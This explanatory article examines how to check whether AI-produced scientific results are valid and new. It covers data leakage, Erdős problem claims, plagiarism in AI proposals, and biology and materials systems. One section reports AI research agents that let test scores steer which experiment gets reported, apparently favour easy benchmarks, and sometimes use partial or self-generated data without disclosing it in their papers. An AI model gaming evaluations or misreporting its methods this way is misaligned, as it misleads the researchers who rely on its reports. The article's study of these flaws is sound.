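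In one of them, David Muchlinski and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict whether a civil war would begin. They compared it with three logistic regression models from earlier studies. More than 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all. They filled the gaps with a program that estimates missing values from the rest of the data.

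The program filled in missing values using the training and test data together, including the outcomes that were meant to stay hidden. If a war had begun in a test case, the program filled in values typical of war, and otherwise it filled in values typical of peace. The random forest could then predict the outcome from the filled-in values. Those for peaceful cases often fell in a narrow range, which a random forest can learn to detect and a logistic regression cannot, so the leak helped the new method more than the old ones.

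*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), a preprint of the survey, includes the results before and after correction. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a case where war began above one where it did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Score from the original method, rerun | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Muchlinski and colleagues) | 0.95 | 0.64 |
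| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.78 | 0.54 |

Kapoor and Narayanan made the correction by estimating the missing values from the training data alone. They do not recommend testing on data with so many gaps, so the corrected scores are poor estimates of how predictable civil wars are. But the correction does remove the evidence that the random forest was better.

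A simulation of 2,000 cases shows how strong the effect can be. Each case had one variable, which tended to be higher when the outcome was war. With complete data, the best possible method would classify about 69% of cases correctly, because the values for war and peace overlap. The simulation then deleted some of the values and filled them in with Muchlinski's method. Deleting values should have lowered accuracy towards 50%, but the measured accuracy rose as more values were deleted.

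### Two AI research systems and four flaws

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for similar flaws in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task and produce a finished paper. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. Each item is a row of symbols in four possible shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The systems had to write a program that learned the rule from labelled rows.

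The researchers first tested whether the systems would choose easy benchmarks. They offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names, listed the best existing score on each, and asked each system to choose four. They ran each system 1,000 times, though not every run named a dataset. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets, compared with 18.0% when the researchers left out the existing scores. But the instructions had asked the systems to explain how the chosen benchmarks suited their algorithm's strengths, which may have encouraged them to choose easy ones.

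To detect leakage, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the rows. In half of the runs, only the test data and the validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a program, contained wrong labels. In the other half, the training data did too. Even if a program has learned the rule perfectly, its answers won't match the wrong labels, so it cannot score much above 80% or 70% unless it has seen the test labels. One Agent Laboratory run showed the pattern expected without leakage, with 99.6% accuracy on clean training data and 79.8% on test data with a fifth of the labels wrong.

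Each system did 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one percentage point, after testing on only part of the data. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded it five times, and three of those runs reported 100%. The scores alone suggested leakage, but the code and logs showed that the system had used part of the dataset or generated its own data, sometimes without disclosing this in its paper. Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system had used the test data during training. Their method could have missed a program that used the test data but still scored below the limit, and many programs scored close to 50%.

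The researchers tested for a third flaw, choosing whichever measure of success gave the better result. They defined two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours, and arranged the wrong labels so that one would come out lower. They ran each system 40 times. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was higher. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 usually reported both, but in 16 of its 40 runs it replaced them with something else. The choices were arbitrary, but the researchers found no evidence that either system was picking the better result.

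The clearest problem was in how the systems decided which experiment to develop or report. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five experiments and ranked them from best to worst, with training, validation and test scores all in the same order. They then reversed only the test scores. A sound selection step would not use test scores, so it would choose the same experiments as before. The table gives the results of 200 trials in each condition.

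| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems give the test scores to the part that selects programs, so the test answers influence the published result even if no program trains on them. This distorts results more when the test is small. If a system tries 20 programs that are all guessing, the luckiest will score about 59% on a test of 100 items, but only about 51% on a test of 10,000, the size used here. Many scientific datasets are closer to 100 items.

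Accounts of this study's findings differ. In a conference talk, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems look at test data. The summary published with the talk adds that they do this during training and that they pick easier benchmarks. The paper contradicts the claim about training and supports the claim about benchmarks only for The AI Scientist v2. The paper is the better source because it lists the result of every leakage run. Kasirzadeh may have been referring to the selection step, where the systems do use test scores.

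Luo and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could catch these flaws. They gave a language model a mix of flawed and sound projects, having inserted some of the flaws themselves. The model classified 51.4% correctly from the finished papers alone, about the same as guessing. When it also had the code and logs, it classified 74.0% correctly but still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Similarly, Kapoor and Narayanan could not have found any of the errors in the civil war papers without the code and data.

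## How can a correct result be checked for novelty?

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and had made progress on 11 others. Erdős problems are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, collects them on a website that lists each one as open or solved. Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems but that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

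According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), earlier posts about the work had been more careful. On 12 October Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". The mathematician Mark Sellke then described the ten problems as "listed as open". "Finding" a solution can mean working it out or locating it, but Weil's words "previously unsolved" left only the first meaning.

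On Bloom's site, "open" had a weak meaning. In a reply quoted on Slashdot, Bloom explained it as "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who ran the search with GPT-5, write in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that in practice the label meant at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had this label, and many of them had received little attention. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a mathematician who tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems, warns that a problem can stay open for 50 years because nobody seriously tried to solve it.

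### From 700 open problems to four new answers

Google DeepMind met the same difficulty on a larger scale. During one week in December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems the site then listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia is built on Gemini Deep Think and includes a verifier that checks answers written in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct.

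Mathematicians on the team, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly removed wrong answers until 27 candidates remained for specialists to study more closely. The team could not give a clear verdict on 12 of the 212 answers, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 had fundamental errors and 63 were technically correct. But 50 of those 63 answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Only 13 answered the intended question, and the team sorted these into four categories.

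| Category | Erdős problems | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | 652, 1051 | Gave the first correct solution that the team knows of |
| Partial AI solution | 654, 1040 | Gave the first known solution to one part of the problem |
| Independent rediscovery | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | Gave a solution, after which people found an earlier one |
| Literature identification | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | Pointed to a solution already in print |

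Feng and colleagues count the four problems in the top two rows as apparently new. That count was once nine. It fell as they searched the literature, and the totals fell again when they showed the solutions to outside experts and once more after they published. Every reduction came from sorting out the literature, not from a mathematical error. They found this search longer and harder than checking the proofs, and they call their final classification "at best, an upper bound on novelty".

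The new solutions were modest. Problem 654 is whether, given *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the horizontal axis, at positive and negative powers of 2, and half on the vertical axis, at positive and negative powers of 3. A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2^j and −2^j on the horizontal axis, so the *n*/2 points there give it only *n*/4 different distances. The points on its own axis add fewer than *n*/2, for a total of fewer than 3*n*/4. No four of the points lie on a circle, because that would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3.

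This answers the question as the site stated it. But Erdős had elsewhere added the condition that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the construction. Aletheia's answer to that version was wrong. The team's experts judged that none of the four solutions would make a research paper by itself. They thought only problem 1051, about whether a certain kind of infinite sum is irrational, had some wider interest.

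### Subconscious plagiarism

The four "independent rediscoveries" may not all be rediscoveries in the strict sense, which requires that the earlier answer never reached the system. The team read Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not taken its solutions directly from the published ones. But nobody can tell from a log whether the model saw a solution in training or picked it up from an intermediate source. Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model reproduces knowledge from its training without attribution.

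The AI solutions to Problem 397 may have drawn on a solution in the models' training data. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof tool called Aristotle, later produced the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) identifies as Problem 3 of Day 1. Olympiad problems circulate widely online with their solutions, so both models had probably seen something similar. The matching counterexamples don't confirm this, because a problem simple enough for a school competition may have one obvious counterexample that any capable solver would find.

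Problem 397 had already been solved, so a later solution is not a discovery, even if the model derived it independently. But whether the model derived its solution or recalled the earlier one still matters for giving credit. A mathematician who half-remembers a theorem may recall the source when asked, whereas a model's account of where an idea came from is generated text and may not be accurate.

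### What a proof checker cannot check

Mathematicians increasingly write AI proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement. The computer does not compare the proof with the literature, so it accepts copied and new proofs alike. Researchers could not easily add this comparison, because they have translated only a tiny proportion of published mathematics into Lean.

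A Lean proof also doesn't show that the formal statement is the question people cared about. Aletheia gave some of its 50 technically correct but irrelevant answers because nobody had given it the definitions used on Bloom's site. Terms such as "convolution" have several accepted meanings, and Aletheia often chose the wrong one. In other cases the site had copied a problem incorrectly or Erdős had misstated it. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as Erdős had stated it in one paper, but outside experts then explained that this version was flawed. A solution to a misstated problem may well be new, but perhaps only because nobody had a reason to solve that version.

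The same gap affects much larger collections. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results OpenAI released in October 2026. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Why every attempt should be counted

On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues reported their failures prominently. Otherwise, readers would have learned about the four solved problems but not about the 137 wrong answers or the success rate of 0.6% (four in 700 attempts). In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao writes that in most public evidence "successes are announced and failures are not". Developers also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature.

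The number of attempts matters for judging novelty as well as skill, because the problems a system solves are not a random sample of those it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 700 problems listed as open have forgotten solutions and the other 600 are unsolved. The forgotten ones are likely to be easier, since somebody has already solved them, and their solutions may be in the training data. If the system solves 10% of the forgotten ones and 1% of the rest, it will have 10 old results and 6 new ones. Five in eight of its successes would then have earlier solutions, compared with one in seven of the listed problems. For Aletheia, the actual share of successes with earlier solutions was nine in thirteen.

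Solving a problem listed as open is a reason to search the literature again. Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, human mathematicians very rarely publish a result that somebody else already had. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems so often turn out to be already known because they are too simple to have attracted attention if a person had found them.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems for its October 2026 release, and it arranged the resulting papers into 372 groups. OpenAI lists 63% of the groups as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. They also note that only ten of the results came with the prompts, so outsiders cannot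 see what the model was told in the other cases.

A success rate can still mislead if it is unclear what is being counted. In May 2026 a second Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those seven. For their own benchmark, they chose 68 open conjectures in advance, gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture on the same budget, and reported every outcome. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other models resolved none.

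Feng and colleagues add that claims about AI speeding up science tend to leave out the time people spend on failures. In their project, people had to check wrong proofs, work out what a question meant and search for earlier solutions when a proof was correct.

### AI-generated ideas in machine learning

Research proposals are harder to check than theorems, because two proposals can describe the same method in different words and neither has a precise statement to search for. In a study by Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written proposals for research on language models as more novel than human-written ones, but nobody had asked the experts to look for copying.

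In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source. The 13 experts, mostly doctoral students and recent graduates in language processing, examined 50 AI-written documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of these, all new proposals, with Si's code and the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each topic expert chose three of five proposals in their own area. Developers had already published the other 14 documents as examples of what their systems could do. Four were proposals from Si's study, and ten were papers from the first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist.

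The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers point by point. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted both 4 and 5 as plagiarism, and emailed the earlier papers' authors to ask whether they agreed. Those authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The share was 36% when cases where the authors could not be reached were included. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples.

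One of them was a proposal from Si's study called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Its method matched that of a 2023 paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty about its answers step by step, but it renamed the parts, for example calling the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The reviewers in Si's study had not noticed the match, and an author's search using the paper's own vocabulary would probably have missed it too.

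The experts were told to look for plagiarism, which may have led them to overstate the similarities. In four cases, the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The 24% figure already reflects those changes, though researchers may also tend to see their own work in other people's. A more serious limit is that all 50 documents came from AI systems. Human-written proposals might also do badly when readers are looking for plagiarism, so the study does not show that AI systems borrow more than people do. The scores also measure only overlap, so they do not show whether a system retrieved an idea or rediscovered it.

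### Automated novelty checkers

Systems that generate ideas usually include an automatic check for earlier work. The check in Si's system discarded only about 1% of proposals, and the documents that scored 5 had passed such checks. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals, then asked two models to detect the copying under different conditions.

| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
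|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search of Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal and the model's own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

When given the source paper, both models usually recognized the copy, so most of the difficulty lay in finding that paper. Gupta and Pruthi also gave 36 proposals to Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers. Neither tool detected any of the copying, even though these were easy cases in which each proposal came from a single paper. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results do not show how often the tools would wrongly flag an original proposal as copied.

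The AI Scientist's novelty check had further weaknesses, according to *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes search queries, reads what Semantic Scholar returns, and repeats this until it reaches a decision or runs out of rounds. The keyword search can miss a paper that uses different terms. The model may also have to compare the idea with more than 100 papers, and language models tend to overlook instructions in such long inputs. If the model never states a decision, the program treats the idea as novel, although an inconclusive search is no evidence of novelty. In an evaluation by Beel and colleagues, which the paper cites, the system classed micro-batching as novel, though it is a well-established way of training neural networks on small portions of data.

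Their own Idea Novelty Checker searches more widely. It looks for papers by keyword and likely title, and matches the text of the whole idea against passages from papers. It ranks the results by general similarity, then a language model reranks the closest ones by whether they share the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application. Finally, a model compares the idea with the top papers, guided by examples the researchers labelled.

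The checker agreed with the researchers' labels about 13% more than existing methods did, but the test had only 32 ideas, so the difference is about four ideas at most. Shahid and colleagues compared it with the checks in the AI Scientist and Si's system by giving all three the same ten papers for each idea. This compared their judgement fairly but did not test their search for papers, where Gupta and Pruthi had found the main problem.

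Even people who have read the same papers do not always agree on whether an idea is novel. Two of the researchers labelled 51 ideas as novel or not and reached a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They had defined an idea as novel if it differed from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, or if it combined these in a new way or applied them to a new field. This definition is lenient enough that a proposal to test veltrosin on scarred lungs again, but with a different kind of scan, would count as novel.

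People can check more thoroughly, but this takes a lot of work. In *CodeScientist*, Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) ran 250 automated experiments on 50 AI-generated ideas, and their system put forward 19 discoveries. Outside reviewers read the papers, and the researchers inspected the code and tried to replicate the results. Six of the 19 passed these checks as at least minimally sound and incrementally novel.

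### What a prior-art search must cover

A prior-art search should include the publications of the person who posed the problem. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced online that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem 333, which he believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by an AI. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice now" and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

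A search for the problem by name would miss other earlier solutions. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to problem 205 resembles an argument that a user had sketched on the problem's own discussion page. A search therefore has to cover the same mathematics in different notation, work older than the question, competition papers, and online forums.

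A literature search also has to look for stronger results that contain the new one. Aletheia's solution to problem 652 follows almost immediately from a published theorem about how often points and curves in the plane can meet. Aletheia cited a 1992 paper for this theorem, but the team could not find it there and used a similar one from a 1998 paper. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the remaining AI solutions, perhaps as special cases of general theorems, and never published them because they seemed unimportant, a possibility no search can rule out.

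The method of proof needs its own literature search, because a new theorem can rest on somebody else's idea. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by Astra, a model that was then unreleased. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* said that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. One improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller and a collaborator published in 2016. The other settled a long-standing question about whether simpler groups, a kind of algebraic structure, can approximate every group in a certain way. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

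Both theorems were new. But OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade, and it later corrected the wording. Miller said the omissions pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, another critic, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit earlier ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity.

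Deciding whether two arguments are the same takes expert judgement. GPT-6 Astra disproved one Erdős conjecture in six separate attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom's initial impression was that the six proofs contained three distinct arguments. They caution that such comparisons are subjective and take time. Researchers should therefore show a result to specialists, including those who wrote the closest earlier papers, before calling it new. They should also state which sources they searched and when, so that others can extend the search. Evaluators can avoid much of this work by using famous open problems, or research problems whose solutions nobody has released, as the First Proof project does.

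### The value of forgotten solutions

Finding a forgotten solution is useful even though it is not a discovery. Sawhney and Sellke say that mathematicians have wasted a lot of effort on Erdős problems that someone had already solved. Sawhney used to search for references by hand, then tried ChatGPT, which "just told me there was a reference", he recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. Besides the ten full solutions, the search with GPT-5 found partial results on ten other problems and corrected a misprint in one more. The Decoder reported at the time that Tao saw this kind of work as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, especially where papers are scattered or use inconsistent terms.

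The same ability can help researchers check whether other AI results are new. Aletheia had traced problem 333 to the literature more than two weeks before Barreto's announcement. But it is not reliable enough to establish novelty on its own. Of the nine problems in the Aletheia study that turned out to have earlier solutions, Aletheia identified the existing solution for five, and people had to find the other four.

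## Were the AI discoveries announced in biology and materials science new?

In biology and materials science, a successful experiment can show that a drug acts on cells or that a crystal exists, but not whether someone already knew this. Five AI research systems have drawn particular attention in these fields since 2023: Google's Co-Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin, Edison Scientific's Kosmos, Berkeley's A-Lab and Microsoft's MatterGen. Their developers all reported some kind of validation.

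### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses from the literature, others criticise them, and a tournament of pairwise comparisons ranks the hypotheses. Its best-known test was about cf-PICIs, stretches of mobile DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Most phages infect only one species or strain, yet identical cf-PICIs are found in many species.

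José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found out how cf-PICIs get into different bacterial species after years of experiments, but had not released the answer. A cf-PICI makes its own virus head, packed with its DNA, but no tail, and a phage's tail determines which bacteria it can enter. The tailless heads leave the cell and attach to tails from other phages, including phages that infect other species. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Co-Scientist gave five ranked hypotheses, and the first was that the heads interact with the tails of a wide range of phages. A BBC report quoted on Slashdot said that Co-Scientist took two days and that nobody had published the team's hypothesis.

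Nobody had published the whole finding, but much of it was in print. In 2023 the same team had reported that cf-PICIs spread by taking phage tails, though they thought the elements took tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The researchers gave that paper to Co-Scientist. According to Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, the later advance was the finding that the tails can come from unrelated phages. Co-Scientist therefore had to drop a restriction on an idea it had been given. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. The magazine suggested that the system may simply have missed the apparent limitation that had held the researchers back.

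This was a rediscovery, and the 2023 paper gave Co-Scientist a large hint. Co-Scientist could not have retrieved the full answer, but a system that could only find and rephrase that paper would already have mentioned tails. The match is therefore weaker evidence that Co-Scientist can make discoveries than matching an unpublished answer would normally be. The researchers gave the same question to other leading AI models, and none produced the right hypothesis. That suggests the last step was not trivial, although Google staff co-wrote the study and it rests on one question. The BBC also reported that one of Co-Scientist's other hypotheses had not occurred to the team. If experiments confirmed that hypothesis, it would be better evidence of discovery than the match.

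Some later accounts have overstated the result. The experiments were done before the system generated its hypothesis, but *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* describes them as validating the hypothesis afterward, "demonstrating end-to-end discovery".

### Old drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google's team and its collaborators also asked Co-Scientist for new uses of existing drugs. According to the summary in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), laboratory tests on cells confirmed its suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. This is early evidence, because many compounds that work on cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

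Gary Peltz of Stanford University ran a more informative test on liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Peltz's single prompt directed Co-Scientist to chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. It also specified testing in organoids, small clusters of human cells that resemble a liver. Co-Scientist proposed three classes of target: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. In the organoids, drugs against HDACs and BRD4 strongly reduced fibrosis. Drugs against DNMT1 did not, and one of them was too toxic to be worth pursuing.

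For comparison, Peltz chose two other targets because they had more support in the literature, and drugs against those did not reduce the fibrosis. Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did, but this is a tiny sample. If two of the five targets were going to work anyway, a random split would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

The Digital Speaker's *AI ‘Superpowers’ or Just a Super Search Engine?* objected that researchers had already studied all the proposed fibrosis treatments. Repurposing always starts from a known drug, so a proposal's novelty depends on whether anyone had connected the drug with the disease before. Researchers had already made that connection for vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs. Dolan reports that Peltz searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis.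 Seven mentioned vorinostat, and two of those reported testing it directly against fibrosis.

So the link between vorinostat and liver fibrosis was not new, and Co-Scientist may have retrieved it. But Co-Scientist picked out a lead that almost everyone in the field had ignored. This surprised Peltz, who was writing a grant application on the subject. His team has since been testing whether vorinostat can reduce established fibrosis, which most patients would need.

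*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper on 19 May 2026, 15 months after the preprint. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Co-Scientist* (2026), still credits the system with "novel hypothesis generation", but calls it a research partner that does not replace scientific or clinical expertise. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) was less enthusiastic, noting that the paper, and one on Robin published the same day, presented only biological data and "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a certain drug would work for a certain disease.

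### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data, though people carry out the experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) announced in *Robin* that the system had found "a novel treatment" for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. The treatment was ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The team wrote that nobody had ever proposed it for the dry form of the disease.

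Given only the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten mechanisms to study. Its top-ranked mechanism was helping the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, to engulf and clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. The researchers tested the top five, and one of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin used the results to propose more drugs. The researchers tested ten of these, and ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, did better than Y-27632.

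It is unclear how much better ripasudil works. The headline figure, a 7.5-fold increase in uptake compared with untreated cells, comes from Robin's analysis. A human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The method, flow cytometry, measures cells one at a time, and the analyst has to decide which to count. Robin had suggested testing uptake with fragments of light-sensing cells, which this layer clears away in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were available.

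Ghareeb and colleagues looked into where the idea had come from and found that Robin's literature search had included one paper showing that Y-27632 helps sluggish retinal pigment cells from human donors engulf material. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow. A 2020 study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had tested ripasudil itself on retinal pigment cells and named their inflammation as a possible cause of macular degeneration. In 2023, *Suppressing Inflammation for the Treatment of Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* discussed the drug in connection with treating both diseases.

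As far as is known, none of this earlier work proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration on the grounds that it helps cells clear debris. Ghareeb and colleagues make that narrower claim in their discussion section, and it is easier to defend than the one in their abstract. Robin combined published facts, much as Don Swanson did with fish oil, and seems to have made the last connection itself.

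By August 2026, *Model Discovery Agent* was calling the result "a real, validated discovery". "Validated" is too strong if it suggests a proven treatment, because such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the publisher's summary of the 2026 *Nature* paper (Nature Asia, 2026).

### Kosmos and the unpublished mouse data

Several of Robin's developers went on to build Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, reported seven discoveries, but their own classification is more modest:

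| What Kosmos did | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduced a finding that was unpublished, or published after the models' training cutoff | 2 |
| Reproduced a published finding without looking it up | 1 |
| Added new support for an existing discovery | 2 |
| Developed a new method of analysis | 1 |
| Made a finding that no human researcher had made | 1 |

Only the last row contains a discovery of a new fact in the strict sense, a proposed mechanism of ageing in nerve cells. In the second row, Kosmos did not open the publication during the run, but the finding could have been in its language models' training data.

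One of the unpublished findings came from an experiment on mice. Kamal and colleagues had switched on certain brain cells that lower body temperature, and the cooling protected the animals' brains from injury. Mice that had the same cells switched on but were kept warm gained no protection. Kosmos was given measurements of small molecules in the brains of 17 mice and asked to find which chemical changes might explain the effect. It concluded, as the original researchers already had, that cooled brains save energy by recycling more of the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

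Mitchener and colleagues stress that, for the 15 molecules that changed most, the sizes of the changes Kosmos calculated matched the original ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). But both analyses started from the same data and compared the same groups of mice, so any competent analysis should give nearly the same numbers. The better evidence is that Kosmos picked out the recycling pathway and interpreted it as the original team had, although it was helped by earlier papers, found in its literature search, that described such recycling as a way to save energy in the cold. Kosmos also tried to rule out the possibility that the brains were making the building blocks from scratch, which cannot be done with single measurements of the amount of each molecule.

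Scientists also checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% (about 11 of 19) for those that combined the two into an interpretation. New scientific claims tend to be interpretations, the type of statement that Kosmos got right least often. Its success on the mouse data therefore gives limited support to the nerve-cell finding, which needs its own experiments.

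### A-Lab's 41 materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds. It measures how each product scatters X-rays, and an algorithm uses the pattern to decide whether the synthesis worked and, if not, how to change the recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

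Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected on X almost immediately, then examined every compound with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new.

Leeman and colleagues' main objection concerned disorder in crystals. Table salt is a regular grid of sodium and chlorine. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the two usually share the same positions at random, and chemists regard the result as a mixture of two known salts. But a crystal is easier to model on a computer if each element has its own positions, so a model may predict an ordered arrangement that looks like a new compound when the real product is the familiar disordered one. They thought this had happened with about two thirds of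 the materials A-Lab claimed to have made.

A-Lab's test of novelty could not catch the mistake because it relied on the Materials Project, a database of computed crystals that contains no disordered compounds of this kind. The developers chose targets that the Materials Project marked as theoretical because they were missing from the main database of experimental structures. Leeman and colleagues also found that the software often fitted the X-ray patterns badly. They argued that, even when a pattern matches the intended compound, the analyst must check whether a known compound, or a mixture of several, would explain it equally well. Three of the compounds were already known because other chemists had reported them after the developers' copy of the database was made but before the A-Lab paper came out.

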